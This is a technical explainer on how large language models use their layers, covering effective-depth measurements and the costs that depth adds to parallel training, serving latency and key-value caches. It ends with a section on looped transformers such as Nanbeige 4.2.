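The logit lens treats an intermediate vector as if it were already in the format the output step uses. If it isn't, the model may have computed the answer several layers before the lens can show it. The last layers can also change an answer instead of refining it. In one test of Phi-4-Reasoning, a 40-layer Microsoft model, accuracy on the hardest problems reached 50% at an intermediate layer but only 10% at the end, where the model often printed a blank line to fill in instead of an answer. The unfamiliar prompt format may have caused this.

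### Whether deeper models use more of their layers

Muhtar and colleagues tested their models, which had 12 to 32 layers and the same width, by replacing one layer at a time with its best linear approximation. A linear map can rotate and stretch a vector, but it applies the same transformation to every input. The researchers counted a layer as effective if replacing it raised the loss by more than 10%.

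| Layers | Parameters | Effective layers | Other layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.9B | 12 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.2B | 13 | 3 |
| 24 | 1.7B | 15 | 9 |
| 32 | 2.3B | 18 | 14 |

In the paper's table, going from 12 to 32 layers added only six effective layers. The exact proportions are uncertain, because the table implies that 100% of layers were effective at 12 layers and 56% at 32, while the paper elsewhere gives 75% and 53%. The fixed threshold of a 10% increase in loss also makes some decline in the effective share likely. If many layers share the work, each does less of it, and fewer will reach that threshold when removed individually.

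Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, defined effective depth as the point where layers switch from removing information to strengthening it. In the Qwen 2.5 family, this point came after a more stable share of the layers than in Muhtar and colleagues' experiment, where the share fell. On HellaSwag, the chat version with 1.5 billion parameters reached it after 17 of its 28 layers (61%), and the 32-billion version after 44 of 64 (69%). The sizes in between had shares of 58% and 64%. The larger Qwen models are generally wider too, which may help explain why their share didn't fall.

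Estimates of effective depth also depend heavily on how it is defined. Hu and colleagues used two other measures based on the logit lens. For the 32-billion base model on GSM8K, the switch to strengthening came 73% of the way up the stack, but predictions read from intermediate layers did not come close to the final ones until 91% or 94%, depending on the measure. By one of these measures, the effective depth of a small reasoning model was layer 24 on one set of problems and layer 1 on another. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

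Csordás and colleagues asked whether the extra layers do anything new. They trained linear maps to predict the vectors inside the 48-layer Qwen 2.5 14B from those inside the 28-layer 1.5B version. The best matches were between layers at the same relative height, so the middle of one model corresponded to the middle of the other. The deeper model therefore seems to spread similar work over more, smaller steps, though they tested only this pair. If it had done what the shallower model did and then gone further, its top layers would have had no good match.

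Smaller steps can still improve a model. Csordás and colleagues compared 132 models on a public leaderboard and found that deeper ones scored higher, even after accounting for width. That comparison doesn't control for the quality or amount of training data, so it can't show how much of the advantage comes from depth.

### Why loss may fall as one over depth

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* proposes that most layers each make a small, rough estimate of the same required change to the vector, and that adding up these estimates cancels some of their errors.

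Suppose that each of *L* layers supplies 1/*L* of the total change, and that its estimate has an error *e* with an average of zero and a variance of σ². The error in the final vector is then

(*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*_L) / *L*

If the errors are unrelated, their sum has a variance of *L* × σ². Dividing the sum by *L* divides its variance by *L*², which leaves σ² / *L*. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the error, so the part of the loss due to limited depth is

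*b* / *L*

where *b* is a constant. Going from 60 layers to 120 halves this part. Adding one layer to a stack of 10 reduces it by about 9%, whereas adding one to a stack of 100 reduces it by 1% of a quantity that is already ten times smaller. Each new layer keeps helping, but in absolute terms the 101st helps about 92 times less than the 11th.

The paper compares this account with two alternatives. One is that each layer handles a higher level of abstraction than the last, in which case easy tokens should need fewer layers and stop changing early. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, only 0.4% of tokens stopped changing early, and those inspected were the first tokens of documents. For the other tokens, each middle layer turned the vector by a similar small angle. The average angle was smaller in deeper Pythia models, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers.

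The other possibility is that the layers follow a smooth path in small steps, as a computer does when it simulates the motion of a planet. Successive steps should then point in similar directions, but in the Pythia models they were nearly unrelated. Further evidence came from training small artificial networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer one. The loss eventually fell with depth *L* as about 1 / *L*³ when the 128-layer network followed a smooth path, but as about 1 / *L* when its layers were unrelated to one another.

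In the fit to DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments, the loss due to depth fell as 1 / *L*^1.2, with an uncertainty of 0.3 in the exponent. That agrees with an exponent of 1 and is far from 3, but the fit can't reliably separate the effects of depth and width. The averaging account is plausible, though the paper acknowledges that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

The account is consistent with the finding that repeating the center layer of Llama 2 ruins the model, because copies of one layer all make the same error, which averaging cannot remove. The middle layers may also form several groups, each with a different function, and average only within the group. In Pythia-12B, for instance, one group of layers appears to retrieve facts about the Space Needle, and a later group selects the city it stands in. If a very deep model has a limited number of such functions, most additional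 layers would just make the groups larger.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

A layer that does little on average could still be essential for a rare problem that takes many steps, and most of the tests above could miss this. If a chain of layers matters for one token in 10,000, ten short math problems probably won't include such a token. Csordás and colleagues partly guarded against this by recording the largest effect of skipping each layer instead of the average, but they could only find effects that occurred in their examples.

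A better check is to see whether a model relies on later layers as problems get harder. Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score, the average position of the layers that influence later tokens, weighted by the size of the influence. It did not rise with the difficulty of competition math problems or with the number of facts that a question required the model to combine. Hu and colleagues compared HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME 2024, a demanding high-school math contest. They also tested models trained to imitate the long written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the share of layers below the switch to strengthening, in the order HellaSwag, GSM8K, AIME:

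| Model size | Layers | Chat version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 61%, 75%, 71% | 64%, 61%, 64% |
| 7B | 28 | 64%, 75%, 68% | 61%, 61%, 61% |
| 14B | 48 | 58%, 69%, 65% | 56%, 65%, 65% |
| 32B | 64 | 69%, 73%, 69% | 67%, 67%, 73% |

The models did not consistently use more layers on contest problems than on grade-school ones, and reasoning training did not increase the share of layers they used. Hu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models do better because they write more steps, not because they compute more deeply at each token. The reasoning models they tested learned by copying another model's answers, so the result may not apply to models that learned to reason through large-scale trial and error.

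Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) object in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* that such comparisons average over all the tokens in an answer. Even a solution to a contest problem is mostly easy tokens, such as common words and copied numbers. They instead used short family stories that end just before a single word, such as "grandson," which the model has to infer from a chain of 2 to 10 relationships. The length of the chain sets the difficulty, and the model has to work out the answer in one forward pass.

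This more sensitive test did show some adjustment. In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the right answer began to appear several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference. Curth and colleagues also copied the vector at a given position and layer from one version of a story into another, to see where the model used each relationship. With longer chains, models generally started moving information between positions at earlier layers.

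The evidence comes from one artificial task and from models of at most 14 billion parameters and 48 layers, many of which answered poorly. It is still enough to reject the claim that models always use a fixed amount of depth. The steep drop in GSM8K performance when layers are removed or run in parallel is further evidence against it, because layers that look redundant on general-knowledge questions can be necessary for a calculation.

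### Training and design can change how a model uses depth

The usual training method could cause unused depth. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) studied models that start shallow and gain layers during training. At each stage, the software copies four layers from the middle of the stack, inserts the copies there and continues training, so the copies can diverge from the originals. The existing method MIDAS copies a fixed block of four, while their variant, LIDAS, copies the four layers closest to the center.

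They compared both with ordinary training and with LayerNorm Scaling, the remedy from *The Curse of Depth*, in 24-layer models with 1.7 billion parameters. The last column covers simple synthetic reasoning tasks, such as keeping track of the values of variables:

| Training method | Loss | Math word problems | Synthetic reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.96 | 13.8% | 34.8% |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 1.97 | 11.0% | 44.4% |
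| MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.1% | 40.9% |
| LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.6% | 47.3% |

The grown models reasoned better at almost the same loss, which supports the objection that average loss can hide the value of depth. They also used more of their layers. On one variable-tracking task, the ordinary model came close to its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. Training also took less compute, since the early stages ran fewer layers.

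Greater use of depth may not explain the whole gain. LayerNorm Scaling raised scores on the synthetic tasks by almost ten points even though its depth score was lower than ordinary training's. After further training on mathematical web pages, LIDAS's lead on word problems shrank from 4.8 points to 1.3, but it still led by about 10 points on the synthetic tasks.

The grown models also show why layer-swapping tests can mislead. Exchanging blocks of four or eight middle layers hurt their performance less than it hurt the ordinary model's, which would normally suggest redundancy. But reversing the order of four consecutive layers could hurt it badly. Kapl and colleagues found a repeating pattern in which each layer has a particular role within its block, such as gathering the results of earlier layers. The blocks are partly interchangeable because they do similar work in sequence, so tolerance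 for swapping them doesn't mean they do nothing.

Changing the connections between layers can have an even clearer effect. *DepthBench* ran two tests on 32-layer models with 400 million parameters. It excluded the first quarter of the layers from both tests because early layers matter in almost every design. The first test skipped a layer and measured how often a later layer's output changed by more than 45%. The second swapped two layers and measured how often the loss changed by more than 15%.

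| Design | Pairs with a strong effect when skipping | Pairs with a strong effect when swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Pre-LN | 1% | 8% |
| Unrestricted hyper-connections | 7% | 35% |
| Full Attention Residuals | 16% | 46% |

As the models became deeper and narrower, loss kept falling only for the two designs with stronger dependence between layers. These designs also generally predicted solutions to science and math problems better at greater depth. Testing only by removing single layers would have missed the difference, because removal reduced the hyper-connection model's accuracy on easy science questions about as little as it reduced the Pre-LN model's.

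What a model learns to predict may also affect how much it uses its later layers. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic and found that later steps of a calculation used later layers. The effect was stronger when the models learned to predict only the answers, not the questions, which are mostly unpredictable. Fine-tuning an existing Llama model on the same kind of problems had little effect. Curth and colleagues did get GPT-2 and Pythia models to use more depth for harder stories by fine-tuning all their parameters, but those models lost their general language ability and failed on chains longer than the ones in training.

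Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models may already use their layers better than the dense models in most of these studies. In Muhtar and colleagues' experiments, an MoE model with one billion active parameters had 94% effective layers, compared with 81% for a dense model of that size. If the same holds at full scale, the largest current models waste less depth than the tests on Llama 3.1 405B suggest.

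## What each added layer costs in training and serving time

Even a useful layer may not be worth the time it takes. The arithmetic per token depends mainly on the number of active parameters, so a model with 1,000 thin layers needs about as much arithmetic as one with 100 thick layers and the same number of active parameters. But the deeper model does it in more sequential steps, and each step adds a delay that extra processors cannot remove. These delays currently have little effect on training, but they add up quickly when a model writes long answers.

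### Dividing a model among processors

The parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 GB at two bytes each, and training needs several times more memory than that. Meta trained the model on NVIDIA H100 GPUs, which have 80 GB of memory each. A developer therefore has to spread each copy of the model over many GPUs.

Tensor parallelism splits every layer across GPUs. With eight GPUs, each holds an eighth of the columns of the first feed-forward matrix and computes an eighth of the expanded vector. It applies the nonlinear function to its part, then multiplies that part by the matching rows of the second matrix. The result has the full width but is only one of eight terms in a sum, so the GPUs must perform an all-reduce, which adds up their results and gives each GPU the total. Attention needs an all-reduce too, after each GPU has processed its share of the queries. *Efficient Large-Scale Language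 Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) counts two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. A 126-layer model thus needs 252 in a forward pass, one after another.

Pipeline parallelism keeps each layer whole and gives each group of GPUs a block of layers, called a stage. When a stage finishes, it sends each token's vector to the next stage. With eight layers per stage, pipeline parallelism needs one transfer where tensor parallelism would need 16 all-reduces, and a transfer between two GPUs also takes less time than an all-reduce. Narayanan and colleagues recommend tensor parallelism inside a server, where the links are fast, and pipeline parallelism between servers.

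According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta split each layer of the 405B model across eight GPUs and divided the stack of layers into 16 stages, so one copy of the model occupied 128 GPUs. At full scale, 128 copies processed different text on a total of 16,384 GPUs.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training the model with 16 pipeline stages and no tensor parallelism. DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 GPUs, so each expert layer had to send tokens to their experts and collect the results. It overlapped these exchanges and the pipeline transfers with other calculations on the GPUs.

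### Idle time in a pipeline

If a batch of text went through 16 stages in one piece, 15 stages would be idle at any moment. Developers therefore split the batch into microbatches, so that stage 1 can start on the second while stage 2 processes the first. Some stages are still idle at the beginning and end of each training step.

Suppose there are *p* stages and *m* microbatches, and each stage needs time *f* for the forward pass of one microbatch and *b* for the backward pass. The last stage can't start until the first microbatch has passed through the other *p* − 1 stages, which takes (*p* − 1) × *f*. After its final backward pass, it waits another (*p* − 1) × *b* while the gradients travel back to stage 1. Its useful work takes *m* × (*f* + *b*). Relative to that ideal time, the idle time is

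(*p* − 1) / *m*

With 16 stages and 64 microbatches, this is 15/64, or 23%. A training step that should take 10 seconds takes 12.3.

Narayanan and colleagues reduced the idle time by interleaving the layers. Instead of layers 1 to 4, for example, the first device might hold layers 1, 2, 9 and 10, and each microbatch would go around the devices twice. If each device has *v* separate blocks, each block takes 1/*v* as long and the pipeline fills and empties faster:

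idle time relative to ideal time = (*p* − 1) / (*v* × *m*)

Using two blocks per device reduces the 23% to 12%, and using eight reduces it to 3%. The number of transfers between devices also grows by a factor of *v*.

Meta needed interleaving because it had few microbatches. On 16,384 GPUs, each copy of the 405B model processed only 16 sequences per step. Even with one sequence per microbatch, an ordinary pipeline would have been idle for 15/16, or 94%, as long as it spent computing. Meta's description implies eight blocks per stage, which lowers this figure to 12%. On 8,192 GPUs, with 32 sequences per copy, it would be 6%. By this calculation, moving from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs should have reduced the speed Meta achieved from 43% of the GPUs' peak to about 41%, which is what Meta reported.

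*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024), a study by the research institute Epoch AI, describes a newer schedule that can remove the idle time altogether. Earlier stages wait only for the gradients of a layer's inputs, so a GPU can put off computing the gradients of its own weights until it would otherwise be idle. With 16 stages, this requires at least 31 microbatches and about twice the memory of the interleaved schedule.

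Pipeline idle time is not a reason to keep models shallow, because none of these formulas includes the number of layers. With 16 stages, a 1,000-layer model has the same idle share as a 126-layer one, and it could use finer interleaving. A deeper model can also be split into more stages, since each stage needs at least one layer.

### How Llama 3.1 came to have 126 layers

Pipelines did affect Llama 3.1's exact layer count. *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta originally planned 128 layers, eight for each of the 16 stages. The first stage also had to store the embedding table and keep more microbatches in progress, so it risked running out of memory. The last stage had to turn the final vectors into probabilities for 128,000 tokens, using a matrix with 2.1 billion parameters, about two thirds as many as a layer.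 With eight layers as well, it would have been the slowest stage, and the others would have had to wait for it.

Meta removed one layer from the first pipeline stage and one from the last, which left 126 layers. The first block in the pipeline then held only the embedding table, and the last held only the output step and the loss calculation.

This explains why Meta chose 126 layers over 128, but not why it started from 128. Either 64 or 256 layers would also have divided evenly among 16 stages. Developers don't need an even division, since DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, which don't divide evenly by 16. *PipeSwift* (2026), a system for serving AI agents, has a similar imbalance because its last stage also drafts and checks tokens. It gives that stage fewer layers and the earlier ones more, without changing the model. Balancing a pipeline can change the number of layers by a few, but it doesn't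 explain why models have about one hundred.

### How depth limits the size of a training run

Extra layers slow a model more when the parameter count is fixed, because a model with four times the layers must then be half as wide. Under tensor parallelism, it needs four times as many all-reduces and, by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas, exchanges twice as much data in total. Its smaller matrices are also harder to divide among GPUs, because each piece must be large enough to use a GPU fully. An H100 calculates much faster than it fetches data from memory, so with 8-bit numbers it needs square matrices with sides of about 900 to reach full speed.

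Adding pipeline stages doesn't solve this problem, because more stages require more microbatches, which makes each microbatch smaller and leaves less work for each GPU at a time. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified model, the smaller microbatches cancel the benefit of the extra stages, so the number of GPUs that can work efficiently grows with the batch size and the square of the width but doesn't depend on depth. Deepening a model therefore gives the same number of GPUs more work to do.

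A training step also has a minimum duration that no number of GPUs can shorten, because the data must pass forward through every layer and the gradients must come back. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction, with a delay of *t* for each:

minimum time per step = 4 × *L* × *t*

They put *t* at 9 microseconds. About half of that is the shortest time they measured for a matrix multiplication on an A100, the GPU before the H100, and the rest allows for the network. A 100-layer model then needs at least 3.6 milliseconds per step.

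Llama 3.1 405B was far from this limit. Its batch of 16 million tokens required about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which take roughly six seconds at the speed Meta reported. The minimum time for 126 layers is 4.5 milliseconds, less than a thousandth of that.

The minimum would matter only in much larger runs. A larger model needs more training tokens, and if the batch size stays the same, it needs more steps. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 20 tokens per parameter, so for *N* parameters and a batch of *B* tokens,

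minimum training time = 4 × *L* × *t* × 20*N* / *B*

The largest dense model that could be trained in three months with 100 layers and a batch of four million tokens has about 430 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ operations, half a million times as many as were used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

Ten times the depth reduces the largest possible parameter count to a tenth. The number of training tokens falls in proportion, so the largest possible training run shrinks by a factor of 100. The same square law applies to a lower threshold, the point at which slow data transfer starts to waste a large share of the GPUs' time:

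| Layers | Minimum time per step | Waste becomes serious | Absolute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 ms | 2 × 10²⁸ operations | 2 × 10³¹ operations |
| 200 | 7.2 ms | 5 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 | 36 ms | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁹ |

The first row comes from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, and the other two rows apply their square law. With 1,000 layers, waste would become serious at only about five times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers stress that their estimates could be wrong by a factor of 10 or even 100, so the threshold might be well above or below any run a developer would plan.

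A larger batch raises both limits, because they depend on the ratio of batch size to depth. Meta's batch was four times the size assumed here, which would raise the limits 16-fold. But above a certain threshold, a larger batch barely reduces the number of steps a model needs. Researchers disagree about how fast this threshold grows with training compute, and under the most optimistic assumptions the limits almost disappear.

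Erdil and Schneider-Joseph conclude that larger batches and wider, shallower models could allow much larger training runs, but they say they found little good research on how much performance a shallower model would lose.

### Time per token when serving a model

Depth is more expensive once a model is in use, because it normally has to finish one token before it can start the next. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, divides the time per token into two parts:

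time per token = *L* × *n* × *t* + (time to read the weights or do the arithmetic, whichever is longer)

Here *n* is the number of times the GPUs have to synchronize in each layer, and *t* is how long each synchronization takes.

GPUs have to read the weights from memory for each forward pass, and the time this takes depends on the number of parameters, not on how many layers they fill. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 405 GB at 8 bits per parameter, and an H100 can read about 3.3 TB per second, so eight H100s need at least 15 milliseconds to read the weights, and sixteen need at least half that. Many users can share one reading of the weights, and in a mixture-of-experts model the GPUs read only the experts that those users' tokens use.

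Synchronization time grows with every layer. Suppose a model needs two all-reduces per layer and each takes 10 microseconds. With 126 layers, synchronization takes 126 × 2 × 10 microseconds, or about 2.5 milliseconds, per token. With 1,000 layers it takes 20 milliseconds, which would limit the model to 50 tokens per second even if everything else were instantaneous.

Ten microseconds is an optimistic round number. Erdil derives a better estimate from the timing figures in NVIDIA's own communication software:

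*t* = 6.8 + 1.2 × (GPUs per server − 1) + 10 × log₂(servers), in microseconds

For one server with eight GPUs, this gives 15.2 microseconds. Synchronization then takes 3.8 milliseconds per token with 126 layers and 30 milliseconds with 1,000, which lowers the deeper model's ceiling to 33 tokens per second.

Adding GPUs reduces the reading time but slows each synchronization. The next table applies Erdil's figures to Llama 3.1 405B and to a hypothetical 1,000-layer model with the same number of parameters. It assumes that every all-reduce involves all the GPUs.

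| GPUs | Reading the weights | Synchronizing 126 layers | Total, 126 layers | Synchronizing 1,000 layers | Total, 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15.3 ms | 3.8 ms | 19.2 ms | 30.4 ms | 45.7 ms |
| 16 | 7.7 ms | 6.4 ms | 14.0 ms | 50.4 ms | 58.1 ms |
| 32 | 3.8 ms | 8.9 ms | 12.7 ms | 70.4 ms | 74.2 ms |

The real model gets faster with a second server and slightly faster again with four, but the 1,000-layer model slows down once its GPUs span more than one server. Its best speed is about 22 tokens per second, compared with 79 for the real model.

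These totals leave out smaller delays. Erdil estimates that a GPU takes about 4 microseconds to start a matrix multiplication, and each layer runs at least four in sequence. That adds about 2 milliseconds for 126 layers and 16 milliseconds for 1,000.

Erdil also finds the best possible speed for a general model, assuming the operator is free to choose the number of GPUs. For large dense models with width *d*, the shortest time per token grows approximately as

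*L* × *d*^(2/3)

Doubling the parameter count by adding layers therefore doubles the time, while doubling it by adding width raises the time by only 26%. If the parameter count stays fixed, the time grows as *L*^(2/3), so going from 126 layers to 1,000 makes the model take about four times as long. The more detailed figures in the table give a factor of 3.6.

Specialized hardware supports the view that synchronization is the main obstacle to speed. Groq's chips have up to 80 TB per second of memory bandwidth, 24 times that of an H100, but according to Erdil, its service was only two to three times as fast as the best NVIDIA-based ones. If reading the weights took up most of the time, the gap should have been much larger.

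A pipeline doesn't speed up a single answer, because each token still has to go through all the stages in order. Running the same layers repeatedly saves memory for weights, but each repetition adds delay.

Ordinary differences in depth add little latency. Going from 61 layers to 93 adds 64 all-reduces, or about one millisecond per token on eight GPUs. Latency therefore doesn't explain well why a model has a particular number of layers within the usual range, though it is a strong reason not to build one with 1,000.

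### Communication in mixture-of-experts models

Most large open models now use experts, so in each expert layer the GPUs must send tokens out and collect the results, as in DeepSeek-V3's training. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) calculates how fast the model could run if each GPU held one expert and processed 32 tokens at a time. Over network links that carry 50 GB per second, sending and collecting would together take 121 microseconds per layer.

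To keep the GPUs busy, DeepSeek splits tokens into two groups and computes on one while transferring data for the other. Each layer then takes at least twice the communication time, or 242 microseconds. For 61 layers, that is at least 14.8 milliseconds per token, or at most 67 tokens per second. A 1,000-layer model with the same communication time per layer would produce at most about four tokens per second.

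The faster links in NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 system, which connects 72 GPUs at 900 GB per second, cut DeepSeek-V3's theoretical time per token to 0.82 milliseconds, or about 1,200 tokens per second. The same calculation for 1,000 layers gives 74 tokens per second. Zhao and colleagues count only the time it takes to move the data. If each exchange also took 6.8 microseconds to start, which is Erdil's figure for NVIDIA's software, the 122 exchanges in a 61-layer model would add 0.83 milliseconds. Faster links can reduce the time each layer adds, but fixed delays then make up a larger share of it.

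Meituan designed LongCat-Flash to need fewer exchanges. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* gives theoretical times for the expert part of each layer in three models. Multiplying them by the listed number of layers shows the advantage:

| Model | Layers as listed | Expert time per layer | Expert time per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61 | 77 microseconds | 4.7 ms |
| Qwen3-235B | 94 | 29 microseconds | 2.7 ms |
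| LongCat-Flash | 28 | 60 microseconds | 1.7 ms |

A LongCat-Flash layer takes slightly longer than a DeepSeek-V3 layer, but Meituan calculates a lower total time for LongCat-Flash because it has fewer layers. Meituan also estimates that LongCat-Flash costs $0.09 per million output tokens, compared with $0.17 for DeepSeek-V3 and $0.15 for Qwen3-235B. However, each LongCat-Flash layer counts as two ordinary ones, so the model is nearly as deep as DeepSeek-V3. Meituan got most of the speed by using experts half as often and overlapping their communication with other work, rather than by reducing depth.

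The network connecting the GPUs can affect speed more than the model does. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated the 43-layer DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 192 combinations of network and software settings. Communication took up 96% of the time on average, and the slowest combination took about 21 times as long as the fastest. An operator with a badly configured network would gain far more speed by fixing it than by removing a few layers.

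### Memory for earlier tokens

Each attention layer also needs memory for the text so far. To avoid recomputing the keys and values of earlier tokens, the software stores them in what engineers call the key-value cache. In ordinary attention, every token adds

2 × *L* × (number of key-value heads) × (size of each head) × (bytes per number)

For each token, every layer stores a key and a value for each key-value head. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each with eight key-value heads of size 128. At two bytes per number, that makes 516 KB per token, so a text of 100,000 tokens takes up 52 GB, almost two thirds of an H100's memory.

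With 1,000 such layers, the cache for the same text would take up 410 GB, more than five H100s can hold. The GPUs also have to read the cache again for each new token, which on eight H100s takes about 2 milliseconds for 126 layers and 16 for 1,000. When many users are served together, the GPUs can read the weights once for all of them, but they have to read each user's cache separately.

Zhao and colleagues give figures for three models that separate the effect of depth from that of attention type. Qwen2.5-72B stores 328 KB per token across 80 layers. Each layer stores as much as one of Llama's, so the difference between their totals comes entirely from depth. DeepSeek-V3 stores only 70 KB per token, about a seventh of Llama's total. Having about half as many layers as Llama reduces the total by a factor of 2.1. Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which stores one compressed vector per layer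 instead of separate keys and values, reduces it by a further factor of 3.6.

Z.ai made a similar change between GLM-4.5 and GLM-5. According to Raschka, GLM-4.5 has 92 layers and needs 368 KiB of KV cache per token, while GLM-5 has 78 layers and needs 88 KiB. Removing 14 layers would have cut the cache by only about 15%, so most of the reduction comes from the switch to MLA.

A layer can work without a growing cache. Moonshot's Kimi Linear uses ordinary cached attention in only 7 of its 27 layers, and Alibaba's Qwen3 Next in 12 of 48. The other layers keep a state of constant size, so the models' caches grow by only 8 and 24 KiB per token, respectively. Cache size was a serious drawback of depth in models like Llama 3.1, but designers can now add layers with little effect on it.

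### Designs that shorten the wait

PaLM and Command A+ run attention and feed-forward blocks in parallel within each layer. Erdil calculates that this layout can cut the sequential synchronizations per layer from four to two when an operator splits the matrices along both dimensions across many GPUs. The time per token then falls by about 37%, according to the formula for the best possible speed. Erdil considers the gain minor in training but significant in serving.

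Other developers use fewer layers. Mistral AI says in its announcement of *Mistral Small 3* that the 24-billion-parameter model has "far fewer layers than competing models" to shorten each forward pass. Raschka lists its successor, Mistral Small 3.1, with 40 layers, compared with 62 for Google's similar-sized Gemma 3 27B. Mistral reports that Small 3 generates 150 tokens per second and is more than three times as fast as Llama 3.3 70B on the same hardware, with similar quality. Small 3 has only a third as many parameters as the Llama model, so depth explains only part of the difference. Still, this is a rare case of a developer saying publicly that it limited depth for speed.

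OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models have 36 and 24 layers. Raschka describes the smaller one as wider and shallower than the comparable Qwen3 model, which has 48. A model this small can run on one GPU without all-reduces, but the GPU still has to start at least four matrix multiplications per layer. By Erdil's figures, having 24 fewer layers saves about 0.4 milliseconds per token. Reading the model's 3.6 billion active parameters at 8 bits each takes about 1.1 milliseconds, so the saving matters, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI chose this shape for speed.

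Another approach, speculative decoding, leaves the layers alone and gets more tokens out of each pass by checking a draft, which can come from MTP layers or a separate small model. If the large model accepts each drafted token with a probability of *a*, Erdil's formula for the average number of tokens per pass with *k* drafted tokens is

(1 − *a*^*k*) / (1 − *a*)

With an acceptance rate of 80% and four drafted tokens, speculative decoding produces about three tokens per pass through the large model. Erdil estimates that it doubles the practical speed of Llama 3.1 405B, from 35 to 71 tokens per second, at a similar cost per token. This reduces the speed penalty for depth, but a shallow model can use the same technique.

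### Why long reasoning makes delays more expensive

A few milliseconds per token hardly matter in a short reply, but they matter much more in reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before they answer. Zhao and colleagues point out that these models depend on long outputs for their intelligence. At the best speeds in the table above, 20,000 tokens of reasoning would take Llama 3.1 405B about four minutes and the 1,000-layer model about 15.

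Customers seem to have valued speed highly even before reasoning models became common. To match the speeds and prices that providers offered in 2024, Erdil had to assume that a customer would pay up to eight times as much per token for twice the speed. That estimate depends on Erdil's other assumptions, but if it is roughly right, a slow model would have to be much cheaper or much better to compete.

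The delay also slows training when developers use reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a problem, software or another model grades them, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. More GPUs can produce more attempts at once, but they can't make the longest one finish much sooner. If 1,000 rounds of training each had to wait for a 20,000-token attempt, the waits would total about three days for the 126-layer model and more than ten for the 1,000-layer one. Developers can start the next round before the slowest attempts finish, but the model then learns partly from attempts by an older version of itself.

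A deeper model could make up for its slowness by solving problems in fewer tokens. To break even in this example, the 1,000-layer model would have to use about 28% as many tokens as the shallower one. The shape experiments found no gain from depth that large, but they measured loss and accuracy, not the number of tokens a model needs to reach an answer.

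## Adding depth by running the same layers again

A developer can make a model deeper without storing more layers by sending each token's vector through the same layers several times. Researchers call this recurrent depth, and they call a model that uses it a looped transformer. Looping saves memory but not time. In most experiments, repeating a layer improves a model less than adding a new one, though running part of the stack twice can be worthwhile.

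### What looping saves

Suppose a model stores 22 layers and runs them twice. A token's vector passes through layers 1 to 22, then returns to layer 1 and passes through all 22 again before the model predicts the next token. The model has a depth of 44, and it writes no text between the two passes.

On the second pass, the same weights work on a different vector. They produce different keys and values, so each pass normally needs its own entries in the key-value cache. During training, the gradient flows back through all 44 steps, and each weight receives the sum of the gradients from its two uses.

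| | 22 layers, run once | 22 layers, run twice | 44 different layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored layer weights | 1× | 1× | 2× |
| Arithmetic per token | 1× | 2× | 2× |
| Layers in sequence | 22 | 44 | 44 |
| Key-value cache | 1× | 2× | 2× |

Looping thus removes only one of the drawbacks of depth, the memory needed for additional weights. A GPU still has to fetch each layer's weights again on every pass, because its fast on-chip memory holds only tens of megabytes. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) adds that the growing cache can make running many loops impractical on devices with little memory.

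Running layers twice can still save a lot of memory in a mixture-of-experts model. Each expert layer of Kimi K3 holds about 30 billion parameters, or 60 GB at two bytes per parameter, so running an existing layer again instead of adding a new one would save about 60 GB. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 runs about a third of its layers twice.

### Two passes in Nanbeige 4.2 and four in Ouro

Nanbeige 4.2, a small open model that the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin released in July 2026, uses the 22-layer design described above. Excluding embeddings, it has three billion parameters, whereas a model with 44 different layers of the same size would have six billion.

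According to the company's report, *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), two passes made the model significantly more capable and kept about 75% of an ordinary transformer's "token efficiency," a measure the report doesn't define. The company stopped there because more passes helped only marginally, slowed training substantially and made it less stable. A third pass would have raised the depth to 66 layers and added another 50% to the arithmetic in the layers.

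The team also tried sharing one cache between the two passes, which halved the cache but reduced the gain from looping, so the released version keeps separate entries for each pass. Training the looped model from scratch worked much better than converting an already trained ordinary model.

Nanbeige 4.2's base model scored 92.7% on the GSM8K math problems, up from 85.9% for its predecessor, and 53.3% on the GPQA science questions, up from 36.2%. Boss Zhipin had also improved the training data, so looping may account for only part of these gains.

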